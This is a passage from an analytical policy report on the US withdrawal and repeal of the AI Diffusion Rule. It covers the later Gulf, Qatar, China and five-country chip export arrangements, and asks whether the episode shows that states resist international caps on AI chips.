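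The same day, Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* (2025) reported that the administration would not enforce the rule. Officials were drafting their own version, which would probably rely on direct negotiations with countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. They also planned new controls on countries that had diverted chips to China, including Malaysia and Thailand. They had not decided what to do about model weights. BIS called the existing rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

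### Two versions of the announcement

BIS made the official announcement on 13 May. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and the agency promised to formalise the rescission and issue a replacement later.

The PDF of BIS's press release, dated 12 May, says "initiated" where the web page, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), says "announced". Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the planned next step as a Federal Register notice, whereas the web page describes it as "a regulation". BIS also softened its wording on Huawei. It had first described any use of Huawei's Ascend chips, anywhere in the world, as a violation of US export controls, but the web page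 refers only to "the risks of using" Chinese chips.

The web page's current wording was probably written after 13 May, despite the date on the page. The law firm Akin Gump used the word "initiated" in its alert of 13 May, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). On 16 May it added a note that BIS had published an updated release.

An agency cannot repeal a regulation through a press release, so "initiated" was the more accurate word. When GAO later asked about the rescission, the Commerce Department answered that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the regulations. Even "initiated" overstated its progress, since the department told GAO that it had not yet taken the steps needed to rescind and replace the rule. The difference in wording had no legal effect, because GAO treated the rescission as only planned under both versions.

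### The official reasons

BIS said it withdrew the rule mainly because the rule would have stifled innovation by burdening companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

The release contains no estimate of compliance costs, licence numbers or lost sales to support the first reason. The department told GAO in January 2026 that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", but GAO's decision quotes no figures for this either. BIS could have cited specific problems that companies had raised, such as the treatment of distributors and repairs.

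The diplomatic reason has more evidence, although BIS named no country. The European Commission, Poland and the Baltic states had protested publicly, and Carnegie reported complaints from India and Israel. "Downgrading" fairly describes what happened to Poland and India, whose buyers had generally needed no licence before. It fits Saudi Arabia and the Emirates less well, because their buyers already needed licences. Washington could have answered the European complaints by adding those countries to the exempt group, as Carnegie proposed, so the complaints were a better argument for changing the list than for withdrawing the whole rule.

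Neither reason concerned the diversion of chips to China. Kessler promised to share American technology with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries, but he did not explain how BIS would track chips without the worldwide licence requirement.

### Why the announcement came that week

The compliance date of 15 May is enough to explain a decision by mid-May. Without a decision, sellers would have needed a licence or an exception for every destination from that date. BIS could have postponed the date, but it would have had to publish an amendment, and foreign governments would still have been negotiating under the threat of a cap.

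Trump's trip to the Gulf, from 13 to 16 May, may have influenced the exact day of the announcement. Bloomberg reported beforehand that it could come before he left, that governments in the region had "bristled" at the restrictions, and that he might announce the start of work on a chip agreement with the Emirates. The official release does not mention the trip, so the connection is an inference from the dates and anonymous sources.

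BIS could have approved far more chips for the Gulf states than the cap allowed through national authorisations, so Trump did not need to withdraw the rule to offer them more. After the withdrawal, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia still needed licences under the 2023 controls. But the withdrawal freed Trump from the published limits and security conditions, which would have been awkward in a negotiation over much larger quantities. Lutnick's interest in using export controls in trade talks makes it plausible that this was a motive, but no official gave it as the reason.

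The decision came before the trip. The file name of the PDF GAO cites begins with "05.07", so officials had probably started drafting the announcement by 7 May. This fits Bloomberg's report and either explanation of the timing.

### Guidance issued with the withdrawal

BIS published three guidance documents the same day. One, on chips used to train AI models, relied on what Reed Smith call catch-all controls. These can require a licence because of what a seller knows about the buyer or the intended use, even if the product could otherwise go to that country without one.

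The second document listed "red flags" that might reveal an attempt to divert chips. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* describes this as a shift towards helping the industry monitor itself. The document relied on sellers to notice suspicious customers, and BIS did not get the certificates and chip counts it would have received under the diffusion rule.

The third document covered Huawei's Ascend and other advanced Chinese chips. It applied General Prohibition 10, which forbids companies to buy, sell, use or service an item if they know that supplying it violated US export rules. BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably made these chips with American technology and without the required licence, so a user in a third country could also be breaking the law.

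None of the three limited how many chips a country could import.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

In practice, the withdrawal returned most exporters to the licence requirements of 2022 and 2023, but the text of the regulations still required a licence for every destination. Exporters therefore had to read the regulations alongside a press release and the older rules to work out which parts BIS was applying. Baker McKenzie noted that BIS had given no timetable for the replacement and no indication of its content.

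Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for rejecting it. On 12 May 2026, GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet final, but that the policy of non-enforcement was a rule the department should have submitted.

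The department had argued that it was only exercising enforcement discretion. It cited an earlier case in which the Justice Department had adopted a "zero-tolerance" policy for prosecuting illegal border crossings. GAO replied that the border policy had changed how often prosecutors acted but not the underlying law, whereas BIS had set aside an entire rule for everyone it covered. GAO also reasoned that a decision with the large benefits for industry that the department claimed could hardly be an internal matter.

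GAO confirmed that the rule remained "legally in effect", but this did not bring the caps back, because GAO cannot make an agency enforce a rule. Companies were therefore relying on a promise not to enforce it, which later officials could have withdrawn without changing the regulations.

#### The requirement that moved

In November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell AI chips to foreign subsidiaries of companies from embargoed countries. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the diffusion rule moved this requirement, for the main data-centre chips, into the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some companies asked whether it had also stopped enforcing the older one.

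The question became urgent on 29 May 2026, when an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS published guidance stating that the 2023 requirement had continued to apply and that the non-enforcement policy covered only other buyers. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that Trump's officials disagreed privately over whether their policy had left a gap. Tech Times puts the possible gap at nearly 18 months, but only a little over 12 months had passed since the withdrawal.

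It is unclear how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in that time. MyInd's *US imposes restrictions on shipment of chips to Chinese entities outside China* cites one industry source who thought the number could be in the hundreds of thousands, but a single anonymous estimate is weak evidence. For scale, 200,000 H100s would equal the caps of four countries. BIS did not order data centres to switch off chips they already had.

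The guidance also means that BIS was applying a small part of the diffusion rule while describing the rule as unenforced. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* points out that the 2023 version of the control applied only if the seller knew who the buyer was. BIS now relied on the diffusion rule's stricter rewrite, under which a seller could be liable without knowing that the buyer had a Chinese parent.

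### The draft of February 2026

In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS planned to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule and issue a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad, as quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 26 February 2026, the Commerce Department sent a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations.

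Alper and Nellis described the proposals on 5 March from a document that Reuters had seen. The conditions depended on how many chips a buyer wanted:

| Number of chips | Possible condition |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | A licence, unless the seller monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented their connection into a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
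| Up to 200,000 | Visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Foreign investment in US AI data centres, or security guarantees |

The draft revived government assurances and made them more important, because even a company from an allied country would have needed them for a large order. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that virtually all AI chip exports would have required American permission.

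However, the draft as Reuters described it had no national cap. Its thresholds determined what a buyer or government had to offer, and a country willing to meet the conditions could have kept buying. The thresholds also counted chips instead of TPP. An order for 200,000 H100s would have equalled about four of the Diffusion Rule's country caps, and one for 200,000 GB300s would have equalled 15. The thresholds would therefore have allowed more computing power with each chip generation unless BIS revised them or defined a standard chip.

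Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters that the draft could reduce diversion and make large data centres more secure. But he objected to its worldwide scope, which he said suggested that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security. The investment condition supports his reading, since a foreign government's spending on US data centres does nothing to protect chips in its own country. The Commerce Department denied that it was returning to Biden's approach and said it was discussing how to formalise the approach it had used in its Gulf agreements.

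The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, 15 days after submitting it. The government website gave no reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official told Freifeld of Reuters that the text "was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine AI leadership with national security. This explanation is credible because Carnegie had described competing factions ten months earlier, but nobody involved confirmed it.

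### The repeal

BIS repealed the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, in a regulation mainly about Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. The accompanying press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention the diffusion rule. (An executive order tells agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Unusually, BIS stated there that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new regulation and directed its release. BIS, which had promised a replacement in May 2025, was therefore not the regulation's main author.

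*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, lists the deleted provisions by section number. The table combines that list with Morrison Foerster's account of what BIS kept.

| Part of the diffusion rule | Outcome in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licence requirement for every country | Removed; BIS restored the earlier country groups and added five countries |
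| Country caps and tiers | Removed |
| Exception for exempt countries | Removed |
| Exception for small orders | Removed |
| Universal and national authorisations for data centres | Removed |
| Controls on model weights, including those produced abroad | Removed |
| Exception for companies manufacturing chips and servers | Kept |
| Coverage of foreign-made chips shipped to any country | Kept |

Along with the model-weight controls, BIS removed a warning sign it had added to its guidance for exporters. In it, BIS had told companies renting out computing power to treat certain training of controlled models as a possible diversion risk, and to check whether the customer could lawfully export the finished weights.

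Gayed's description of the repeal as one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy is accurate for the regulatory text but overstates the practical change. A company selling 5,000 H100s to India needed no licence either before the repeal, on 18 November, or after it, on 19 November. The main gain was certainty, since a future administration that wanted the caps back would have to issue a new regulation instead of resuming enforcement.

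BIS says in the new regulation that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". This is accurate for the caps but less accurate for the whole rule, because BIS had relied on the rule's rewritten paragraph in the May 2026 guidance.

Two provisions survive. The manufacturing exception probably matters most in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, where BIS now requires licences again or for the first time. The coverage of foreign-made chips matters more widely, because without it BIS would have had difficulty applying its new licence requirements to chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Brazil.

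## What the United States used instead of country caps

The Trump administration never issued the simple replacement that BIS had promised in May 2025. Instead, it negotiated chip sales with individual governments and started a programme to promote American AI abroad. In November 2026 it also imposed new licence requirements on data centres with Chinese customers and on sales to five countries. Several of these measures contain numbers, but only the agreement with Qatar gives an official total for a whole country.

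### Chip sales to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The largest number appeared during Trump's Gulf trip in May 2025, when Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country. If all 500,000 were GB300s, one year's imports would equal 38 country caps. The official announcements gave the size of the Abu Dhabi campus in gigawatts but no number of chips, so the 500,000 figure comes only from press reporting.

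In the same week, Nvidia announced that Saudi Arabia's Humain would install 18,000 GB300s in a first phase and several hundred thousand chips over five years. Those were the companies' plans, and the shipments still needed US licences.

The licences came more slowly and covered far fewer chips. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s into the Emirates under earlier licences. In September it had received licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Together, the delivered and newly licensed chips equal about 25,800 H100s, roughly half a country cap.

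On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, according to *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a review of the Gulf deals by the software company iFynx. ServerNews reads this as 35,000 for each company, or 2.7 times the country cap. If the two had to share the 35,000, an equal split would have given each about 1.3 times the cap. Even the full 35,000 would be only about a third of what Reuters had reported as G42's share for a single year.

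Deliveries are harder to establish. As of late October 2026, the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus were still to come, so many of G42's chips were probably not yet in service. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that Humain added 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing to its plans that month, including 50 for an unnamed American customer. The 84 megawatts would run between 34,000 and 42,000 GB300s, depending on whether the figure includes cooling, so the plan would use nearly all of an allowance of 35,000 or exceed it.

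### What the Gulf governments gave in return

The approvals of November 2025 depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The agreements also involved investment. According to the White House's summary of the May 2025 agreement, the United Arab Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. The diffusion rule had asked governments for safeguards in return for a higher cap, but not for investment.

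The bargain also included American operators. Lutnick said in May 2025 that American companies would run the data centres on the Abu Dhabi campus. This arrangement gave Washington some of the control over foreign clusters that Biden's officials had wanted.

The quantity limit for the Emirates lasted less than eight months. On 10 July 2026 BIS ended the licence requirement for the Emirati government and for approved companies. Freifeld reported that these include G42, its affiliate Core42, and American companies operating there such as Amazon, Apple and xAI. The 35,000 limit therefore no longer applies to G42. BIS moved the country into A:5, a group of trusted partners in the export regulations, making it the first Arab state in the group, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026).

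BIS gave several reasons for the change, few of which concerned chips. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, and the Emirates' "key role" during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026. According to Freifeld, BIS also said the Emirates was the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and had over $1 trillion invested in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* described the decision as a reward. In January 2025, by contrast, BIS had said it chose the exempt countries for their measures against diversion. Another government could match few of the reasons given for the Emirates by improving its customs checks.

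### Qatar's 300,000 chips

Qatar's agreement with the United States is the closest successor to a country cap. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set out the terms on 23 November 2026, four days after BIS repealed the diffusion rule. ("SI" is short for super intelligence.) The department will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qai, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

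The department counts chips without specifying a model. Qatar's 300,000 chips would equal six country caps if they were all H100s and nearly 23 if they were all GB300s. The limit therefore becomes looser with each new generation of chips, unlike the country cap.

The Qatari total includes chips for American cloud companies, which the old cap did not. But in its announcement the department promised only to approve exports of up to 300,000 chips. It did not promise to refuse more, so the two governments could agree on a higher number before 2028.

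The requirements cover physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. The department says earlier agreements in the region contained similar terms, but iFynx points out that the detailed rules are not public. No one had reported a confirmed sale by early December. The department presented the agreement as a continuation of a May 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States.

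The table separates the official limits from plans and reports. The last column assumes GB300s where the source does not name an older chip.

| Country | Number | What kind of number | Country caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, May 2025 | 500,000 chips a year | Press report | 38 a year |
| Saudi Arabia, May 2025 | 18,000 GB300s in a first phase | Company plan | 1.4 |
| UAE, September 2025 | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s for Microsoft | Licensed quantity | 0.4 |
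| UAE and Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s, probably for each country | Licence limit | 2.7 each |
| Saudi Arabia, October 2026 | 84 MW | Company plan | 2.6–3.2 |
| Qatar, November 2026 | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Official limit | 23 |
| Israel, November 2026 | More than 200,000 chips by 2030 | Company plan | 15 |

The Israeli figure comes from Nvidia, which said on 30 November that its partners planned to use that many Blackwell and Rubin chips in the country. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026), a Dow Jones report, adds it to Qatar's 300,000 to get the total in its headline. Qatar's number is a maximum that Washington has agreed to, so it isn't comparable to Israel's, which is a forecast of demand.

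### India's terms

India obtained no comparable allocation. In a joint statement on trade in February 2026, India and the United States said they would significantly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs and other goods for data centres, but they gave no quantity of chips. India also said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years, but that target covers energy, aircraft, precious metals and coking coal as well as technology, so it cannot be converted into a number of chips.

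India had less need than Qatar for a promise of access to American chips. Indian buyers generally do not need a licence for them, and India was not among the five countries on which BIS imposed new requirements in November 2026. The promise of continued access that Indian officials reported in June matters mainly as protection against a change in US policy.

### Promoting American exports

The American AI Exports Program promotes exports rather than restricting them. Trump ordered it in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October and called for proposals in 2026. Under the order, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for specific foreign markets. The government can offer loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help for the packages it selects.

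The programme sets no limit on quantity. It does not replace licences, because the order requires every proposal to comply with export controls. Biden's officials had used conditions on large purchases to keep countries within the American system, whereas the programme is meant to keep them there by making the American package easier to buy.

### Rented computing under the 2026 rule

The 2026 rule covers the rental of chips abroad, which commentators debated in January 2025. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position.

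*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the move the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and later returned. Morrison Foerster also mentions worldwide attention to diversion and predictions of close scrutiny by Congress.

A seller now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will use its chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in embargoed countries. That threshold is 1.5 percent of the old country cap, or about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. It applies to the computing power that these customers receive, regardless of the data centre's size. A Malaysian site with 10,000 GB300s could rent 150 of them to a Chinese company without triggering the requirement, but not 300.

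The threshold is low for training. 760 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. It is also low compared with what Chinese companies rent. ByteDance's expected capacity in Malaysia alone would be nearly 600 times the threshold.

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A Chinese company could still rent 11 million TPP at each of 72 unconnected sites and have as much computing power as the old country cap allowed. It could not easily train one large model across those sites, but it could run finished models for many users.

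It is less clear whether several Chinese customers at one site share the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes it as an aggregate for companies from embargoed countries, which suggests that ten customers with 5 million TPP each would together exceed it. In the preamble, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity", which could mean that each customer has its own threshold. The law firm's reading fits the rule's purpose better, since a customer could otherwise avoid the threshold by splitting its work among subsidiaries.

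The requirement also applies if a data centre that bought its chips for local customers later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. The owner, operator or other party making the transfer then needs a licence. Sites that already provided this much when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these existing arrangements are contestable. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January.

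BIS reviews these applications case by case and has not set a total for them, so it could approve one Chinese customer's use of 100,000 chips and refuse another's use of 1,000. The 12 million TPP threshold determines when a company must ask permission and does not cap what BIS may permit. The rule also does not appear to cover Chinese companies that rent from data centres inside the United States, because the requirement applies to chips exported or transferred abroad.

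### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS describes these countries as presenting an unacceptable risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS set no quota for any of the five.

For small buyers, the licence requirement is stricter than the diffusion rule would have been. A Malaysian university that wanted 500 H100s could have used the rule's exception for small orders, but it now needs a licence.

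Companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, are exempt from the five-country requirement if the seller reports certain information. They no longer face the 7 percent limit either, so Oracle could build all it had planned in Malaysia without keeping a fixed share of its chips elsewhere. The exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones more clearly than the diffusion rule did, because that rule's cap left local companies an allowance.

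The exemption does not cover the requirement for Chinese customers, which applies to data centres in any foreign country. An American company in Johor can import chips for its own use or for Malaysian customers, but it needs permission to rent more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies such as ByteDance. Under the same wording, G42 would need permission to do this in Abu Dhabi, even though the Emirates is exempt from ordinary chip licences.

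In the rule, BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them, require new licences for chips, or lower their status in the export regulations. It could also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on a trade blacklist or temporarily bar exports to them. Import restrictions are a severe threat to a country that sells heavily to the United States, and they could affect factories that have nothing to do with AI.

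This resembles IAPS's proposal to penalise countries that fail to enforce the controls. Threatening a penalty may work faster than offering a reward such as a higher cap, but BIS has to judge whether a government is tolerating evasion or has tried and failed to find it, as a small country with few investigators might.

### How the five governments responded

Malaysia had the most to lose. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit, roughly $30 billion, in data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Projects that depended on Chinese demand for AI were at risk. Lenders had become nervous before the rule appeared. On 13 November, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that, according to banking executives, about half of the financing deals for planned data centres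 had stalled. The rule's final text cannot have caused those delays, though they may reflect expectations about it.

The Malaysian government first promised to comply. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that data-centre operators should follow the new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that, speaking in Shenzhen, he also asked Washington to clarify the licence requirements and the treatment of data centres that serve third parties. The second question affects many Malaysian sites, which rent space or computing power to foreign companies.

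Johari's ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements, and Malaysia was investigating alleged re-exports of chips, according to Bernama's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). A week later, the government was preparing advice for operators about companies on American blacklists. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor.

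By 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had expressed concern about the restrictions but accepted the rule for American companies, citing their investment in Malaysia's chip industry. But he rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

Malaysia gives up little by accepting the rule for American companies, since BIS has exempted them from the five-country licence. The rule mainly affects other investors, and Anwar refused to accept limits on them. But Malaysia cannot give those investors American chips. If it lets a Chinese company build a data centre, BIS can still refuse to license the chips for it. Anwar's position would lead to a real dispute only if Malaysia declined to help enforce the rule and BIS treated that as tolerating evasion.

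Singapore was more reserved. It was reviewing the controls on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). It was already working with Malaysia and the United States against smuggling. It is unclear how the governments of Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil responded.

### A volume limit on sales to China

The policy BIS adopted in January 2026 for sales to China limits volume by a ratio rather than a fixed number. According to BIS, an exporter must show that the total TPP of a chip model sent to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of the TPP of that model shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the model's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application.

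If American customers had received 1 million H200s, for example, China and Macau could receive 500,000, or ten times the cap for one country. If Americans then bought another 200,000, the limit would rise by 100,000. The ratio lets foreign capacity grow only when domestic capacity grows faster, as did the diffusion rule's percentages for American cloud companies.

To use this route, chips must also have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, and must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the policy. Nvidia therefore cannot design a new chip for China and claim an allowance for it. As American buyers move to newer models, their H200 purchases should slow, and the Chinese limit should level off.

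The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. An independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must check its customers. Trump said in December 2025 that the US government would take 25 percent of the proceeds.

BIS licensed the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The total included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. If every chip had the TPP of an H200, their combined TPP would equal more than 17 country caps. The number of chips licensed is also more than six times the median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024.

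The committee's records mark the approvals "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If the 50 percent limit applied to all of the more than 879,000 approved chips, American customers would need to have received about 1.76 million chips of the same models. Some of the licences may predate the January policy, so the total does not show whether BIS applied the limit strictly.

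Under the policy, a Chinese company's chances of getting a licence depend on where it wants the chips. BIS kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In early 2026, Alibaba was therefore more likely to get a licence for H200s in China than for the same chips in Malaysia, whereas a policy based only on country risk would have favoured Malaysia.

### The instruments compared

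Unlike the uniform country cap, the later instruments apply to particular companies, governments or chip models, and most leave the quantity to officials.

| Instrument | Who faces the limit | Unit and amount | Who decides | In exchange for what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap, never enforced | Buyers with ordinary licences in one capped country | 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 | BIS, under a published rule | Government assurances could double it |
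| Approvals for G42 and Humain, 2025 | Two named companies | Up to 35,000 GB300s, probably each | Commerce Department | Security and reporting, alongside investment in the United States |
| Emirates' exemption, July 2026 | No limit for approved companies | None | Commerce Department | Official reasons include help against Iran, trade and investment |
| Qatar agreement, November 2026 | Qai and American operators in Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Commerce Department, by agreement with Qatar | Security, customer checks and monitoring, alongside an economic partnership |
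| American AI Exports Program | No limit | None | Commerce Department selects proposals | Companies offer a full American package and may receive federal support |
| 2026 rule, rented computing | Foreign data centres serving companies from embargoed countries | Licence needed above 12 million TPP, no total | BIS, case by case | No fixed exchange |
| 2026 rule, five countries | Buyers without a US headquarters or parent | Licence needed, no national total | BIS | US-based buyers are exempt if sellers report |
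| Sales to China, January 2026 | All buyers of one chip model in China and Macau | 50 percent of the TPP of that model shipped to US customers | BIS, case by case | US testing, customer checks and a share of the proceeds |

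## Whether the episode tests states' willingness to accept caps

The United States limited the AI chips that most countries could import, several governments protested, and the United States withdrew the limit after four months. The episode would be discouraging for anyone designing an international agreement on AI if it showed that states will not accept limits on the chips they hold. That conclusion depends on four claims: that the rule limited what states could hold, that the capped states refused the limit, that their refusal ended it, and that they would treat other limits the same way.

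Each of these steps is open to doubt. The cap covered only chips sent under ordinary licences, so it did not limit a country's total. Capped governments complained and lobbied, but none publicly refused to comply, and BIS had not asked for their consent. BIS cited damage to foreign relations when it withdrew the rule. But American companies also wanted the rule withdrawn, and Trump's officials wanted to bargain over chips, so this might have happened even if no foreign government had objected. The step from this limit to others is the weakest. Poland complained mainly about its rank and about not being consulted, and neither complaint would apply to an equal limit that Poland had helped to negotiate.

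### What a fair test would need

An episode would test whether states will accept limits on their chips if those states lived under a limit, or rejected one, in roughly the following conditions.

| Condition | Why it matters | The diffusion rule | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit binds | A government gives up nothing by accepting a limit it will never reach | Most capped countries would have stayed far below it | For a few countries, on paper |
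| The limited state can consent or refuse | Compliance without a choice is not acceptance | The supplier imposed the cap | No |
| The strongest party accepts some limit too | States may accept restraint only if the leader shares it | Total US holdings had no cap | No |
| The state gets something in return | The price of acceptance becomes visible | Assurances could double the cap | Partly |
| Observers have time to see conduct | Statements made before a deadline cost little | BIS withdrew the rule two days before compliance began | No |

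The offer of a higher cap was the part of the rule that came closest to testing states' willingness to accept caps. But no government is known to have accepted the offer, and four months was too short to tell whether a government disliked it or was still studying it.

Even if BIS had enforced the cap until the end of 2027, it would have been hard to tell from the results whether states accepted it, because a supplier can hold a country below a ceiling whether or not its government agrees. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the dual-use goods under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A low chip count in Malaysia in 2027 would therefore mostly have shown that the licensing system worked. Evidence that Malaysia accepted the cap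 would have had to come from its own actions, such as whether it prosecuted smugglers or bought Chinese chips instead.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 came much closer to a fair test of whether states will accept caps. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) includes it among the precedents it surveys. The United States and Britain each accepted a ceiling of 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships, and Japan accepted 315,000. All the parties had signed the treaty, and its limits were tight enough that the strongest navies scrapped ships. Japan stayed in for more than a decade but had long resented its lower ratio, and it gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. The result is mixed, but it shows how long one great power tolerated an unequal limit it had agreed to, and the diffusion rule produced no evidence of that kind.

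The simple conclusion also runs together four questions:

- whether capped states accept a limit that others set
- whether they accept conditions in exchange for chips
- whether the supplier's government sustains a limit that costs its own companies sales
- whether rivals accept equal limits.

### A limit set by others

The strongest evidence for pessimism is Poland, which lobbied for months against a cap it was far from reaching. If a close ally objects this much to a limit that barely affects it, other states will presumably object more to one that hurts. Harithas thought the rule itself was the insult. He wrote that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". The Diplomat described the rule as creating a two-tiered world order in which a small group of countries would dominate the rest. Winter-Levy warned in a Carnegie Endowment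 commentary, published the day the rule was released, that other nations might view as coercion what American officials considered responsible security policy.

This reading has implications well beyond one export rule. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI chips, so a limit that froze holdings at or near present levels would keep nearly every other state behind for as long as it lasted. If rank alone provokes resistance, such limits would meet it no matter how many chips they allowed.

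The nuclear comparison that scholars often make only partly supports this argument. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, likened the diffusion rule to American control of nuclear technology during the Cold War. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is openly unequal because it recognises five states with nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members, yet about 190 states have joined. India never joined, and objected to this division into two classes.

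Finke argues that the treaty's members accepted inspections they might otherwise have found too expensive or intrusive because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. The treaty also promised states without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology, and it committed the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. In early 2025, by contrast, the governments that protested about chips argued about rank, investment and supply. They showed little sign of sharing the fear that motivated the cap, and the United States had not promised any restraint of its own.

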